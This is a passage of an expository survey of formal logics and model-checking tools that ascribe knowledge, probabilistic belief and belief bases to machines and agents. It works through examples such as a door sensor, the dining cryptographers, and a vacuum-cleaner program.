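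The arithmetic is easy, but the number of histories doubles with every reading, reaching about two million after 20 steps. MCK avoids listing them by storing each function Pᵏ as a decision diagram, a graph that tests true-or-false variables in a fixed order and ends in a number. The diagram merges branches that would continue identically. For the door machine, the probability of a history depends on how many readings were "closed", not on their order, so a few hundred nodes can replace the two million entries. MCK adds and multiplies whole diagrams, so it can process all the histories together. However, some functions have no compact diagram, and a bad ordering of the variables can make the diagram much larger.

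PRISM, a widely used probabilistic model checker, works directly with the prior on runs. To check an agent's degree of belief with PRISM, the user must specify a particular sequence of observations to condition on, whereas a single formula in MCK covers every possible sequence.

### Experiments on two security protocols

In oblivious transfer, Alice has two secret messages, *m*₀ and *m*₁, and Bob wants to read one of them. Alice must not find out which one he chose, and Bob must not learn the other. In a protocol by Rivest, a trusted third party prepares two random strings, *r*₀ and *r*₁, and a random bit *d*. Alice gets both strings, and Bob gets *d* and the string *r*_*d*.

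If Bob wants message *c*, he sends Alice the bit *e* = *c* ⊕ *d*, where ⊕ means "exclusive or". She replies with *m*₀ ⊕ *r*_*e* and *m*₁ ⊕ *r*_(1 − *e*). Bob can use his string to recover only the message he wanted. Alice learns nothing about his choice from *e* because she doesn't know *d*.

Huang and colleagues used MCK to confirm three properties: Bob is certain that he has the message he asked for, Alice considers both of his choices equally probable, and Bob considers no possible value of the other message more probable than another. (The model assumes that the two messages differ, so he can rule out one value.) With 35-bit messages, the system has more than 5.7 × 10⁷³ states. The running time doubled about every four bits, and their fitted curve gives roughly 20 minutes for 35 bits on a desktop computer with 4 GB of memory. Each extra bit would multiply the running time of a method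 that listed every state by at least 128. The check with probabilities took less than twice as long as the corresponding check of knowledge.

Running times were less encouraging for the dining cryptographers problem. Each cryptographer tosses a coin and shows it to the neighbour on the right, so everyone sees two coins. They all announce whether their two coins match, except that anyone who paid the bill announces the opposite. An odd number of "different" announcements means one of them paid. Huang and colleagues tested groups of three to six, and the running time grew exponentially with group size, and more steeply with probabilities than without.

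Probabilities matter here because knowledge is a weak test of anonymity. If one cryptographer assigns probability 0.999 to a particular colleague having paid and 0.001 to another, he doesn't know who paid, but the payer has hardly stayed anonymous. Huang and colleagues therefore checked four stronger conditions from the literature:

- Possible innocence: nobody else's degree of belief that the payer paid is above 1 − ε, here 0.9.
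- Probable innocence: it is not above 0.5.
- Beyond suspicion: the payer seems no more likely to have paid than any other candidate.
- Conditional anonymity: the others learn nothing about who paid beyond the fact that one of the group did.

For four cryptographers with fair coins, the verdicts depended on each one's prior probability of paying. Suppose cryptographer 1 is *n* times as likely to pay as each of the others, and the probability that none of the four pays is the same as the probability that cryptographer 2 pays. If cryptographer 1 pays, each of the others ends up with a degree of belief of *n* / (*n* + 2) that cryptographer 1 paid.

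| *n* | Degree of belief that 1 paid | Possible innocence | Probable innocence | Beyond suspicion | Conditional anonymity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 2 | 1/2 | yes | yes | no | yes |
| 3 | 3/5 | yes | no | no | yes |
| 19 | 19/21 | no | no | no | yes |

The cryptographers follow the same protocol in every row. Conditional anonymity holds with fair coins because they hide who paid, whatever the others suspected beforehand. It fails with biased coins because they make some patterns of hidden coins, and therefore some payers, more probable. With coins 11 times as likely to land heads as tails, all four conditions fail even if everyone is equally likely to pay. An inspector could test the coins because they are part of the protocol, but the probability that a rich cryptographer pays for dinner is not part of it.

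### Counting states instead of assigning probabilities

In *A Computationally Grounded, Weighted Doxastic Logic*, Chen, Primiero and colleagues try to reduce this reliance on outside probabilities. Their logic, COGWED, has formulas such as B≥₀.₉φ, which means "the agent believes φ to degree at least 0.9", and two ways of calculating the degree. Both depend on the agent's present local state and use no memory beyond what that state contains.

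The first way is to count. Let [*g*] be the set of global states that the agent cannot distinguish from the present state *g*, and let V(φ) be the set of states where φ is true. Then

degree of belief in φ = |[*g*] ∩ V(φ)| / |[*g*]|,

where the bars stand for the number of states in a set. A degree of 1 is the same as knowledge.

The second way uses a Markov chain. Let πₙ(*s*) be the probability that the system is in state *s* after *n* steps. The agent may not know how many steps have passed, so Chen and colleagues combine all the times, using a discount factor β that is at least 0 and less than 1:

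π̂ = (1 − β)(π₀ + βπ₁ + β²π₂ + …)

degree of belief in φ = π̂([*g*] ∩ V(φ)) / π̂([*g*]).

In their example, a machine starts in a working state and breaks with probability 0.1 at each step, after which it stays broken. The agent cannot tell the two states apart. Counting gives a degree of belief of 1/2 that the machine is broken, because one of the two states is broken. The second method uses the probability that the machine is still working after *n* steps, which is 0.9ⁿ. Summing over *n* gives a degree of belief of (1 − β) / (1 − 0.9β) that it is working and 0.1β / (1 − 0.9β) that it is broken.

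| β | Degree of belief in "broken" by reachability | By counting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.47 | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.5 |

We can think of β as the probability that the system continues for another step before the agent considers the question. The average number of steps is then β / (1 − β), which is 9 for β = 0.9 and 99 for β = 0.99. Chen and colleagues leave the modeller to choose β for each scenario. They reject the simpler option of using long-run probabilities because the agent would then be certain that the machine was broken, even at the start.

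The second method also gives an answer to the Sleeping Beauty problem. It weights each point by the probability of its run, discounts that weight by β for every step, and rescales, so it is a discounted form of Elga's rule. If a day counts as one step, Beauty's degree of belief in heads when she wakes is 1 / (2 + β). This approaches 1/3 as β approaches 1 and 1/2 as β approaches 0, so choosing β means taking a position in the dispute over the problem.

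Chen and colleagues call the counting method computationally grounded, in Wooldridge's sense, because nobody has to supply weights. The method treats all indistinguishable states as equally likely, which they defend as the assumption that adds the least information. But the result depends on how finely the modeller describes the system. When the original door machine reads "closed", it could be in *r*₁ or *r*₄, so counting gives a degree of belief of 1/2 that the door is closed, whatever the fault rate. If the modeller splits *r*₄ into two states, one for a dirty lens and one for a loose wire, the degree falls to 1/3, although the machine is the same.

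For the dining cryptographers, counting gives the right answer when the coins are fair and everyone is equally likely to pay. Chen and colleagues checked that if one of the others paid, a cryptographer believes to degree 1/(*n* − 1) that any particular one of them did. Their prototype took 0.11 seconds for three cryptographers and 47 seconds for 14, a case with about 5 × 10²⁶ possible states, though far fewer reachable ones. But counting gives the same verdict if the coins are biased or one cryptographer nearly always pays, as long as the same states remain reachable, whereas these changes altered MCK's verdicts. Chen and colleagues also timed the reachability method on a longer version of the machine that breaks. It took 0.13 seconds with 100 states and about 26 minutes with 10,000.

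Counting was also applied to a model of Air France flight 447, which crashed after ice blocked its speed sensors and the crew failed to recognize a stall. The model has about 160,000 reachable states. In 25 of these, the aircraft is stalling but the pilot's degree of belief in a stall is below 5 per cent, and in five of those 25 it is below 1.5 per cent. In those five, the nose is up, the speed sensor is faulty, and the aircraft is flying so slowly that the stall warning has switched off. Lowering the nose would be the right response, but it would increase the speed and set off the warning again.

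Finding those five states is useful because a designer could add a cockpit indicator that stays on at low speed. The figure of 1.5 per cent is less reliable. The model has no failure rates, so the figure is only the proportion of indistinguishable states that are stalls, and it could change if the modeller divided speed into ten levels instead of five. Chen and colleagues argue that counting suits pilots who don't know how often components fail, but a pilot who doesn't know the exact rates may still consider some failures much more likely than others.

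### Choices that the model leaves open

MCK's algorithm needs a probability for every event, including the agents' decisions. When these probabilities aren't available, a modeller can leave some choices open and check what happens however the agents make them. A scheduler is a rule that settles all the open choices, and it plays the same role as the adversary in Halpern and Tuttle's work.

The choice of which schedulers to allow affects the result. Suppose the door machine may print either "the door is closed" or "the door is open" after each reading. A scheduler with access to the door's actual state could always choose the true statement, but the machine has only the reading, so in the first building it can be right at most 98 per cent of the time. A scheduler is uniform if each agent's choices depend only on what that agent has observed.

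Delgado and Benevides introduced PETL, a logic for such systems, in 2009. It combines knowledge with statements about the probability of future events. The original version allows every scheduler, uniform or not, but *Model Checking Probabilistic Epistemic Logic for Probabilistic Multiagent Systems* (Fu, Turrini and colleagues, 2018) restricts it to uniform ones. In both versions, an agent's knowledge depends only on its current observation. PCTLK, a similar logic by Wan, Bentahar and Ben Hamza (2013), also defines knowledge by the current local state, but it has no open choices. According to Fu and colleagues, Wan and his coauthors translate PCTLK formulas into an ordinary probabilistic logic and check them with PRISM.

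PETL doesn't produce degrees of belief in the sense of probability given the local state, because its probability operator gives the probabilities of future events from the actual global state. For the door machine with fresh readings, PETL can express that the machine knows its next reading will be correct with probability 0.98, but not that the door is closed with probability 0.98 given the present reading, because PETL's probabilities are those for bets against an opponent who knows the complete global state.

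| Method | What the agent's attitude depends on | Open choices | What the numbers measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCK, as extended by Huang and colleagues | all observations so far | none | degree of belief |
| COGWED, counting | current local state | allowed, with no probabilities | share of indistinguishable states |
| COGWED, reachability | current local state, with β for the unknown time | none | degree of belief |
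| PCTLK | current local state | none | probability of future events |
| PETL, original version | current observation | any scheduler | probability of future events |
| PETL, Fu and colleagues | current observation | uniform schedulers only | probability of future events |

Fu and colleagues prove that, even with a single agent, no algorithm can check all PETL formulas if uniform schedulers may use the whole history of observations. Their tool therefore handles only memoryless schedulers, which choose actions based only on the current observation, and turns the problem into equations. For each set of states that an agent cannot distinguish, a 0-or-1 variable shows whether the agent takes a given action there. Another variable for each state gives the probability of reaching the goal from there. Z3, a general-purpose solver, then finds the choices that maximize or minimize this probability.

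If two states lead only to each other, the system will never reach the goal from either, so both probabilities should be 0. The equations, however, allow any probability as long as it is the same for both. Fu and colleagues add variables that count the steps to the goal. They set the probability to 0 where there is no path.

They tested the tool on two robots crossing a grid in which each cell may make a robot disappear. Finding the largest probability that a robot reaches its goal took about 90 minutes on a three-by-four grid, with 196 states. In another test, they computed the largest probability that both robots survive and the first always knows that the two are in different cells. On a two-by-five grid, this probability was 0 if the robots could not detect each other and about 0.34 if they could tell whether they shared a cell.

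### Questions that no algorithm can settle

MCK's restriction to a fixed time is hard to remove. Van der Meyden and Patra prove that if an agent has perfect recall, no algorithm can determine, for every finite Markov chain, whether the agent's degree of belief in a basic fact can ever exceed a given number, such as 95 per cent. The corresponding problem for knowledge without probabilities is decidable, so an algorithm can always determine whether such an agent ever comes to know something.

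Checking degrees of belief is still hard when the agent remembers only the time and its current observation. Van der Meyden and Patra show that deciding whether such an agent's degree of belief ever equals a given number is at least as hard as the Skolem problem, the problem of deciding whether a sequence ever reaches zero when each term is a fixed linear combination of earlier terms. The Skolem problem dates from the 1930s and was still open when they wrote in 2015. Checking formulas that multiply probabilities at different times is known to be undecidable.

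Fixed-time questions are still useful because many protocols finish after a known number of steps. People also still use MCK for belief in other senses. For example, Alpturer and colleagues used it in 2025 to check beliefs that depend on an agent being nonfaulty.

### Belief and trust between agents

In the models so far, one distribution is both the actual chances and every agent's prior. *Reasoning about Cognitive Trust in Stochastic Multiagent Systems* (Huang, Kwiatkowska and Olejnik, 2019) separates the actual chances from the agents' priors. The paper is about trust between people and autonomous machines, which depends on what one agent believes about another's goals and intentions.

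Each agent in the model has a set of goals and one intention, and the intention determines how it acts. Other agents can see its actions but not its goals or intention, so they use preference functions, which assign probabilities to the goals and intentions that another agent might adopt. An agent's degree of belief in a possible history is the probability of that history given everything the agent has observed, calculated with the agent's own preference functions.

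They illustrate this with a game. Alice has $10 and Bob has $5. If Alice invests her money with Bob, he turns the total into $40 and either shares it equally or keeps it all. Alice invests with probability 0.9 if she is active and 0.3 if she is passive. Bob's preference function gives probability 2/3 to her being active. The probability that she is active and invests is therefore 2/3 × 0.9 = 0.6, and the probability that she is passive and invests is 1/3 × 0.3 = 0.1. When Bob sees her invest, his degree of belief that she is active rises to 0.6/(0.6 + 0.1) = 6/7.

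Bob's degree of belief depends on the preference function he starts with. Huang and colleagues suggest that an agent with no prior information could treat all the possibilities as equally likely, which would make Bob's degree of belief 3/4 after the same observation. If he shares only when his degree of belief is above 0.8, then whether he shares depends on the choice of preference function.

Alice's beliefs can also differ from the actual chances. In the example, Bob always shares if his goal is to be a long-term investor, but Alice's preference function gives only a 3/4 probability to his sharing in that case. The model contains both her degree of belief and the actual probability, so we can say that she underestimates how likely he is to share. In MCK's models, by contrast, an agent's prior cannot be wrong about the chances, though the agent may be unlucky.

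The full logic, PRTL*, defines trust in terms of such beliefs. Alice has competence trust in Bob if she believes that he is able to do what she needs, and disposition trust if she believes that he is willing to. Both come in degrees, so a formula can state, for example, that Alice will eventually trust Bob with probability at least 0.9 to complete a task.

Checking these formulas is undecidable in general. If agents never change their goals or intentions, and the formulas concern goals, intentions and chances but not beliefs or trust, the problem is PSPACE-complete. This means that an algorithm can solve it using memory that grows only polynomially with the input, and that it is at least as hard as any other problem that can be solved this way.

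### What a positive result certifies

MCK uses the distribution in the model file to confirm that a machine's degree of belief is at least 0.95. It does not test whether that distribution is correct.

The author of the file may choose a probability distribution over the starting states without noticing. An MCK script describes the possible starting states with a formula, and the tool assigns equal probability to every state that satisfies it. Suppose an engineer declares one variable for whether the door is closed and another for whether the sensor is faulty, and allows every combination. The file then describes a sensor that fails half the time. When the reading is "closed", the machine's degree of belief that the door is closed is 1/2, and the check against 0.95 fails. With a fault rate of 2 per cent, the check succeeds in a file for the first building and fails in one for the second. The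 machine's program is the same in all three files, and MCK's answer is correct for each.

An engineer who is unsure of the distribution can repeat the check with different ones, as in the experiments on the cryptographers' coins and priors. If the answer stays the same over every plausible distribution, uncertainty about the prior matters less. If it changes, the engineer needs data from outside the model, such as the proportion of "closed" reports that turn out to be correct, which someone has to measure by inspecting the doors. By Zamir and Moses's theorem, a file that predicts a different proportion is wrong about the building.

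## Belief as something stored in the local state

The accounts of belief so far combine an agent's local state with something outside it, such as a specification, an ordering of runs or a probability distribution. A more direct approach looks for the belief in the local state itself. On this view, the door machine believes that the door is closed because its memory contains a record that it is closed. The record is the same in *r*₄ as in *r*₁, but in *r*₄ it is wrong.

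This approach needs no prior, but it requires an account of how the contents of a memory, which are only numbers or symbols, amount to a claim about a door. It also requires a way to determine what else the agent believes because of what it has stored.

### A percept and a set of plausible hidden states

Su, Sattar and colleagues (2005), in *A Computationally Grounded Logic of Knowledge, Belief and Certainty*, extend interpreted systems to an agent whose sensors may be wrong without the agent noticing. In their KBC systems, named after knowledge, belief and certainty, each global state has four parts:

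- the visible part of the environment, which the agent's sensors are meant to detect;
- the invisible part, which is everything else in the environment;
- the percept, which is what the agent takes the visible part to be;
- the plausible set, which contains the invisible parts that the agent considers possible.

The percept and the plausible set make up the agent's internal state. The three attitudes have these truth conditions:

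- Kφ, "the agent knows φ", is true if φ holds at every point with the same visible part as the present one.
- Cφ, "the agent is certain of φ", is true if φ holds at every point whose visible part equals the agent's present percept.
- Bφ, "the agent believes φ", is true if φ holds at every point whose visible part equals the percept and whose invisible part is in the plausible set.

Unlike knowledge in an ordinary interpreted system, this K depends on what is visible in the environment, not on the agent's local state. Su and colleagues explain that the agent knows φ if good enough sensors would reveal φ to it. They also describe knowledge as the information that an all-knowing observer would find in the agent's state, but this fits their definition only while the sensors work.

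In one example, a robot moves among four squares arranged two by two. Only the top right square is dirty, but the robot believes that both right-hand squares are. The sensor that detects which direction it moves is broken, so if it moves up from the bottom left square, it may think it has moved right and confuse the top left square with the bottom right one. Similarly, it can confuse the bottom left square with the top right one. The robot's location is the visible part of the environment, and whether its square is dirty is the invisible part.

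The table shows three of the robot's possible mistakes. Su and colleagues do not specify the plausible set for when the robot thinks it is on the left, so the set used in the first row, which contains only "clean", is an assumption.

| Actual square | Percept | Plausible set | The robot knows | The robot is certain | The robot believes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| top right, dirty | bottom left | {clean} | it is top right, on a dirty square | it is bottom left, on a clean square | the same |
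| bottom left, clean | top right | {dirty} | it is bottom left, on a clean square | it is top right, on a dirty square | the same |
| top left, clean | bottom right | {dirty} | it is top left, on a clean square | it is bottom right, on a clean square | everything |

In the first row, the robot knows that its square is dirty and is certain that the square is clean. Only the certainty describes the robot's own view, so the two do not contradict each other.

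The last row is a more serious problem. The robot should falsely believe that it is on a dirty square at the bottom right. But that square is clean in every run of the example, so no point of the system matches both the percept and the plausible set. The robot therefore believes every formula, because there is no point that could be a counterexample. The modeller would have to add runs in which the bottom right square is dirty to give the robot the intended belief. Even a belief stored in memory can be represented only if the situation it describes occurs somewhere in the system's runs.

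Two remarks in the paper also appear to conflict with its definition of belief. Su and colleagues write that if the plausible set is empty, the robot has no idea whether its square is clean, and that if the set contains both "clean" and "dirty", its beliefs are contradictory. Under the definition, however, an empty set leaves no points to check, so the robot believes everything, including contradictions. A set with both members excludes nothing, so the robot believes only what it is certain of. In the remarks, the set seems to list what the robot believes, but under the definition it lists what the robot has not ruled out.

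Knowledge in KBC systems obeys S5, but belief obeys only the weak logic called K, which requires neither introspection nor consistency. Both introspection axioms hold for belief if the system meets two further conditions:

- Wherever the visible part equals the agent's present percept, the agent has that same percept. In effect, it takes its sensors to be accurate.
- At every point compatible with its percept and plausible set, the agent has the same plausible set as it does now.

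Together, these conditions mean that the agent has the same beliefs at every point it considers possible as it has at the present one. Consistency also requires at least one point to match the percept and the plausible set, a condition Su and colleagues do not impose. With all three conditions, belief obeys KD45.

An agent that is certain of φ is also certain that it knows φ. Unlike the similar axiom Bφ ⇒ BKφ discussed earlier, this does not rule out false beliefs, because an agent in a KBC system need not believe what it knows.

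For the door machine, let the door be the visible part, the reading the percept, and the sensor's condition the invisible part. Suppose the machine permanently stores {works} as its plausible set.

| Run | Door | Reading | What the machine knows about the door | What it believes about the door |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *r*₁ | closed | "closed" | closed | closed |
| *r*₂ | closed | "open" | closed | open |
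| *r*₃ | open | "open" | open | open |
| *r*₄ | open | "closed" | open | closed |

The resulting arrows are the ones we first drew by hand, but now they follow from what the machine has stored. They satisfy KD45 even though the system breaks the condition about percepts, because in *r*₂ the door is closed but the reading is "open". The condition is therefore sufficient for introspection but not necessary.

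If the plausible set were {faulty}, a machine that reads "closed" would consider only *r*₂ possible. It would still believe that the door is closed, although in *r*₂ its reading would be "open". The plausible set cannot reverse the belief about the door because Su and colleagues draw percepts from the same set as the visible parts of the environment. The percept "closed" is by definition a percept of a closed door. In a real machine, it would be a voltage or number that someone would first have to translate.

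### Translating memory values into sentences

Alechina and Logan make the translation an explicit part of the model. They describe an agent's local state as a finite number of memory locations, each of which holds one of finitely many values. A fixed mapping *A*ᵢ assigns to each state *s* a set of basic statements and negations of basic statements. One location might hold the output of a temperature sensor, a whole number between −50 and 50, and the mapping might translate the value 20 as "it is 20 °C outside". Belief is then a matter of looking up the present state:

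Bᵢ*p* is true at *s* if and only if *p* ∈ *A*ᵢ(*s*).

The translation is the same whether or not the statement is true. If the sensor sticks at 20 during a frost, the agent still believes that it is 20 °C outside. The translation can also be coarse, so that every value above 20 becomes "it is warm". If the sensor fails and leaves its memory location empty, the agent may have no belief about the temperature.

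An agent can also have contradictory beliefs. If it has two temperature sensors, their values may translate into a statement and its negation. Alechina and Logan point out that this happens only if the agent's program treats the values as information about the weather. If the values translate into statements about the sensors, such as "the first sensor reads 20" and "the second sensor reads 5", the statements are compatible. Even an agent with contradictory beliefs does not believe every statement, because it believes only those the mapping gives it.

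None of the KD45 axioms holds automatically. Fagin and colleagues had already considered models that list the formulas an agent believes in each state, but they objected that belief then has no interesting properties. Alechina and Logan see this as an advantage, since they think the properties of an agent's beliefs should depend on its program. The beliefs of a complete logical reasoner may be closed under consequence, while those of a program that only checks whether a statement is in a database are not.

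Alechina and Logan are mainly concerned with how long reasoning takes. A model in which agents believe all the consequences of their beliefs implies that reasoning is instantaneous, which is a bad assumption for predicting how soon a program will respond. They argue that when an agent answers queries or chooses actions based on its beliefs, it is safe to assume those beliefs are closed under a set of inference rules only if the program uses those rules and finishes applying them quickly compared with the model's time steps.

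A program that applies if-then rules until nothing new follows may meet both conditions. But if the rules include arithmetic, it may never finish, and a modeller who assumes closure would credit it with conclusions it never reaches. A modeller who examines such a program every ten minutes could count only the conclusions it can derive in that time. The safest option is to assume no closure and represent each inference as a separate step of the system.

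For the door machine, the obvious mapping translates the reading "closed" as "the door is closed". The machine then believes this in *r*₁ and *r*₄, but the belief is true in only one of them. It has no belief about its sensor, which seems correct for a device that stores only a reading. When belief was closed under consequence, a machine that believed its reading also had to believe that its sensor worked.

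### Verifying programs that refer to beliefs

Some programming languages for AI agents make beliefs and goals part of the program. They follow the belief-desire-intention model, in which an agent chooses plans based on its beliefs and goals. Alechina and Logan illustrate verification with a vacuum cleaner programmed in SimpleAPL, a simplified version of two such languages. A SimpleAPL agent stores its beliefs in a list and makes no inferences from them, so it believes *p* exactly when *p* is on the list.

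The vacuum cleaner looks after two rooms. Each action requires certain beliefs and changes others.

| Action | Beliefs required | Beliefs afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| move right | it is in room 1 | it is in room 2 |
| move left | it is in room 2 | it is in room 1 |
| suck | it is in a certain room, and its battery is charged | that room is clean, and the battery is not charged |
| charge | its battery is not charged | the battery is charged |

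The program has three rules. If the goal is to clean room 1 and the battery is charged, the vacuum cleaner goes to room 1 if it is not already there, then sucks. A similar rule covers room 2. If the battery is not charged, the vacuum cleaner goes to room 2 if it is not already there, then charges.

The verification uses propositional dynamic logic, in which [*prog*]φ means that φ is true after every possible execution of the program *prog*. An extra operator B expresses that a statement is on the list of beliefs, and G does the same for goals. The axioms describe the effects of each action. They also state that the agent does not have as a goal anything it believes it has achieved (B*p* ⇒ ¬G*p*). From these axioms, automatic theorem provers derived

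G(clean 1) ∧ G(clean 2) ∧ B(charged) ∧ B(in room 1) ⇒ [*prog*³](B(clean 1) ∧ B(clean 2)),

where *prog*³ means three rounds of the program. The vacuum cleaner can start with either room. If it starts with room 1, it sucks there, moves to room 2 and charges, and then sucks in room 2. If it starts with room 2, it moves there and sucks, charges, and then returns to suck in room 1.

The theorem is about the vacuum cleaner's beliefs, not the state of the floor. After the action "suck", the program records that the room is clean even if the motor is broken. In that case, the vacuum cleaner would finish with two dirty rooms and two false beliefs, and the theorem would still hold. To prove that the rooms end up clean, a verifier would also need a model of the rooms and of how reliably the actions change them.

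Alechina and Logan describe how Bordini, Fisher and colleagues verified programs in another agent language, AgentSpeak(F), in 2003 by translating them into the input language of Spin, a general-purpose model checker. In the translation, an agent believes φ if φ is in its stored belief base, and it intends φ if φ is a goal in one of its current or suspended plans. The group had officially adopted a possible-worlds theory of belief, but they did not use an accessibility relation for the checking. Alechina and Logan think this is inevitable for anyone who verifies a real agent program.

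This removes the practical difficulty that van der Hoek and Wooldridge raised, because a tool that can look at the program's list of beliefs doesn't have to derive a belief relation from the program. But this notion of belief is very thin for a program that makes no inferences. Such a program does not believe that the alarm is off, even if it has stored both "the door is closed" and "if the door is closed, the alarm is off".

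### Belief bases

Lorini (2018), in *In Praise of Belief Bases*, defines belief using a belief base, which is a set of formulas that an agent has stored. The agent explicitly believes the formulas in its base and implicitly believes what it could deduce from them. Levesque introduced the distinction between explicit and implicit belief in 1984.

A state *S* consists of a belief base for each agent and a list of the basic facts that are true. The bases may contain formulas about other agents' explicit beliefs. The definitions are as follows:

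- Agent *i* explicitly believes α, written Eᵢα, if α is in *i*'s base.
- A state *S*′ is accessible to *i* from *S* if every formula in *i*'s base at *S* is true at *S*′.
- Agent *i* implicitly believes φ, written Iᵢφ, if φ is true at every accessible state in the context.

In *Exploiting Belief Bases for Building Rich Epistemic Structures* (2019), an agent's belief base represents its private information, and the common ground, meaning what the agents commonly believe, represents public information. The agent's implicit beliefs follow from both together. The context is the set of states compatible with the common ground.

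In Lorini's example, agent 1 has stored *p* and "agent 2 explicitly believes *p*". Agent 2 has stored only *p*, and it is common ground that *p* implies *q*. Both agents then implicitly believe *q*, and agent 1 implicitly believes that agent 2 implicitly believes *q*, although neither has stored *q*.

Suppose the door machine has stored "the reading is closed" and "the sensor works", and that it is common ground that a working sensor reports the truth. In *r*₄, the only run compatible with these assumptions is *r*₁, so the machine implicitly believes that the door is closed. This gives the arrow from *r*₄ to *r*₁. If the machine had stored only "the reading is closed", both *r*₁ and *r*₄ would be accessible, and it would have no belief about the door.

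Explicit belief has almost no logical properties. An agent may have stored *p* ∧ *q* without storing *q* ∧ *p*. Implicit belief is closed under consequence, and it is consistent if every base is compatible with the common ground. Lorini and Romero (2019), in *Decision Procedures for Epistemic Logic Exploiting Belief Bases*, call this condition global consistency. Without it, an agent whose base conflicts with the common ground implicitly believes everything. They also consider a stronger condition, belief correctness, under which everything the agents believe is true, and they use "knowledge" for belief that meets it.

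Neither introspection axiom holds in general. If an agent's base contains only *p*, every state in which *p* is true is accessible, including states in which the agent's base is empty. The agent therefore implicitly believes *p* but does not implicitly believe that it believes *p*. Lorini leaves introspection out of the basic logic because logicians disagree about it. Hintikka, for example, accepted positive but not negative introspection for belief.

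A modeller who wants both axioms could add the requirement that the agent has the same base in every accessible state. Implicit belief would then be knowledge under an assumption:

Iφ = K(A ⇒ φ),

where K means truth at all states in the context where the agent has its present base, and A is the statement that every formula in the agent's base is true. Moses and Shoham's definition had the same form but needed someone to choose A. Here the contents of the machine's memory determine it. An agent has a false implicit belief only if some formula in its base is false or the actual state is outside the context.

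### Computing what follows from a base

A tool can calculate the accessibility relation because it follows from the belief bases. De Lima, Lorini and Schwarzentruber (2023), in *Base-based Model Checking for Multi-Agent Only Believing (long version)*, compare this approach with interpreted systems, which also derive accessibility from the description of a state. Their approach uses the belief base as the local state, whereas interpreted systems treat the local state as an abstract object.

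In their example, committee members 1, 2 and 3 each vote for one of candidates 1, 2 and 3. Each member has written a paper with the candidate of the same number and may not vote for that candidate. A candidate with at least one vote gets an interview. Only candidates 2 and 3 get interviews. The votes are secret, but all the members know the rules and the results.

Member 1, who voted for candidate 2, can work out every vote. Nobody voted for candidate 1, and member 2 may not vote for candidate 2, so member 2 voted for candidate 3. By similar reasoning, member 3 voted for candidate 2. But members 2 and 3 cannot tell whether member 1 voted for candidate 2 or candidate 3, because the results would have been the same either way.

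The modeller writes down only the members' bases, the true votes and the vocabulary of formulas from which each member's base could be built. The model then includes every possible state whose bases come from that vocabulary. De Lima and colleagues' algorithm avoids listing these states by translating the question into a formula about true-or-false variables, which a solver can evaluate using memory that grows only polynomially with the input.

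Belief bases are also convenient for modelling private information. In dynamic epistemic logic, a standard theory of how information changes, a private message to one agent requires two copies of the model, one for the agent who receives the message and one for the others. A series of such messages can make the model exponentially larger. With belief bases, one only has to add a formula to the receiver's base. Lorini and Romero apply this to a robot that works with a person and may need to distinguish what the person has in mind from what the person could work out given enough time.

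Neither explicit nor implicit belief quite matches the everyday notion. Kaplan and Schubert (2000), in *A computational model of belief*, give the example of someone who believes that Fido is a terrier and that terriers are dogs. We would say this person also believes that Fido is a dog, even if they had never stored it. But most people have to think before they can tell that 97 is prime, and we would say they worked it out, not that they had believed it all along.

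Kaplan and Schubert therefore give each agent a "belief machine" with two functions. TELL returns the machine's new state after it receives a sentence, and ASK returns "yes" or "no" to a query in finite time. An agent believes φ if ASK returns "yes" for φ in the machine's current state. The machine may store information in any form, including diagrams, and may make any inferences it can finish in time.

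This also explains how one agent can work out another's beliefs by simulation. If Ann and Mary have the same kind of belief machine, Ann can tell a fresh copy some of the things that Mary believes and ask it about φ. Kaplan and Schubert prove that if the answer is "yes", Mary believes φ too, provided that the machine meets three conditions:

- Telling it something it already believes does not change its beliefs.
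- From its initial state, it can reach any of its possible sets of beliefs by accepting a finite series of sentences without giving up any belief along the way.
- The order of the sentences in such a series does not affect its final beliefs.

### How strongly a base supports a belief

A belief base can also provide degrees of belief without a probability distribution. In *A Computationally Grounded Logic of Graded Belief*, Lorini and Schwarzentruber (2021) define the strength of a belief as the largest number of pieces of information that an agent could lose from its base, whichever they were, and still deduce the belief.

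In *Graded Distributed Belief*, Lorini and Rozplokhas (2025) generalize this by giving each stored formula a weight. A state's implausibility is the total weight of the agent's stored formulas that are false in that state. An agent believes φ to degree at least *k* if φ is true at every state whose implausibility is at most *k*.

A door machine with two sensors might store "the door is closed" with weight 2, from the better sensor, and "the door is open" with weight 1, from the worse one. States in which the door is closed then have implausibility 1, and states in which it is open have implausibility 2. The machine therefore believes to degree 1 that the door is closed. It believes only to degree 0 that the door is open, and it believes everything to that degree, because no state satisfies its whole base. These implausibilities are the same as the ranks we gave the two cases earlier, but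 now they come from weights in the machine's memory.

Lorini and Rozplokhas use the weights to combine the beliefs of several agents. The weight of a formula for a group is the sum of its weights for the members, which treats the members as independent and equal. If two door machines store "closed" and a third stores "open", each with weight 1, the group believes to degree 1 that the door is closed. The strength of the group's disagreement is the smallest weight of information it would have to discard to become consistent, which is also 1 here.

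These degrees depend on how the agent stores its information, as well as on what the information is. Suppose one agent stores *p* and *q* as two formulas, each with weight 1, and another stores the single formula *p* ∧ *q* with weight 1. The two bases have the same consequences, but the first agent can lose either formula and still deduce "*p* or *q*", while the second loses everything if it loses its only formula. Chen and colleagues' counting method similarly depended on how finely the modeller divided the states, but here, at least, the divisions are in the agent's own memory.

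Other work allows bases to change or adds further attitudes. *Multi-Agent Belief Base Revision* (Lorini and Schwarzentruber, 2022) divides each base into a core that never changes and a mutable part that the agent may revise. For the door machine, "a working sensor reports the truth" could belong to the core and "the sensor works" to the mutable part. If a warning light showed that the sensor was faulty, the machine would give up the second statement and keep the first. An extension from 2024 covers goals and preferences, and later work defines an agent's arguments as pieces of information in its base that support a conclusion.

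### Who chooses the translation

Reading beliefs from memory requires a translation, and the modeller seems to choose it. Suppose the door machine stores its reading as a single bit. If 1 means "the door is closed", the machine makes an honest mistake in *r*₄, but if 1 means "the door is open", it is lying whenever it prints "the door is closed". Alechina and Logan require the translation to stay the same from state to state, but both of these translations do.

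We could also translate 1, more reasonably, as "the sensor reads closed", which is true in *r*₄. The machine would then have no false belief there, only a true belief about its sensor, though its printed statement would go beyond that belief. Whether a machine is mistaken can depend on whether we take its records to be about the world or about its own sensors. The same choice determined whether an agent with two thermometers had contradictory beliefs.

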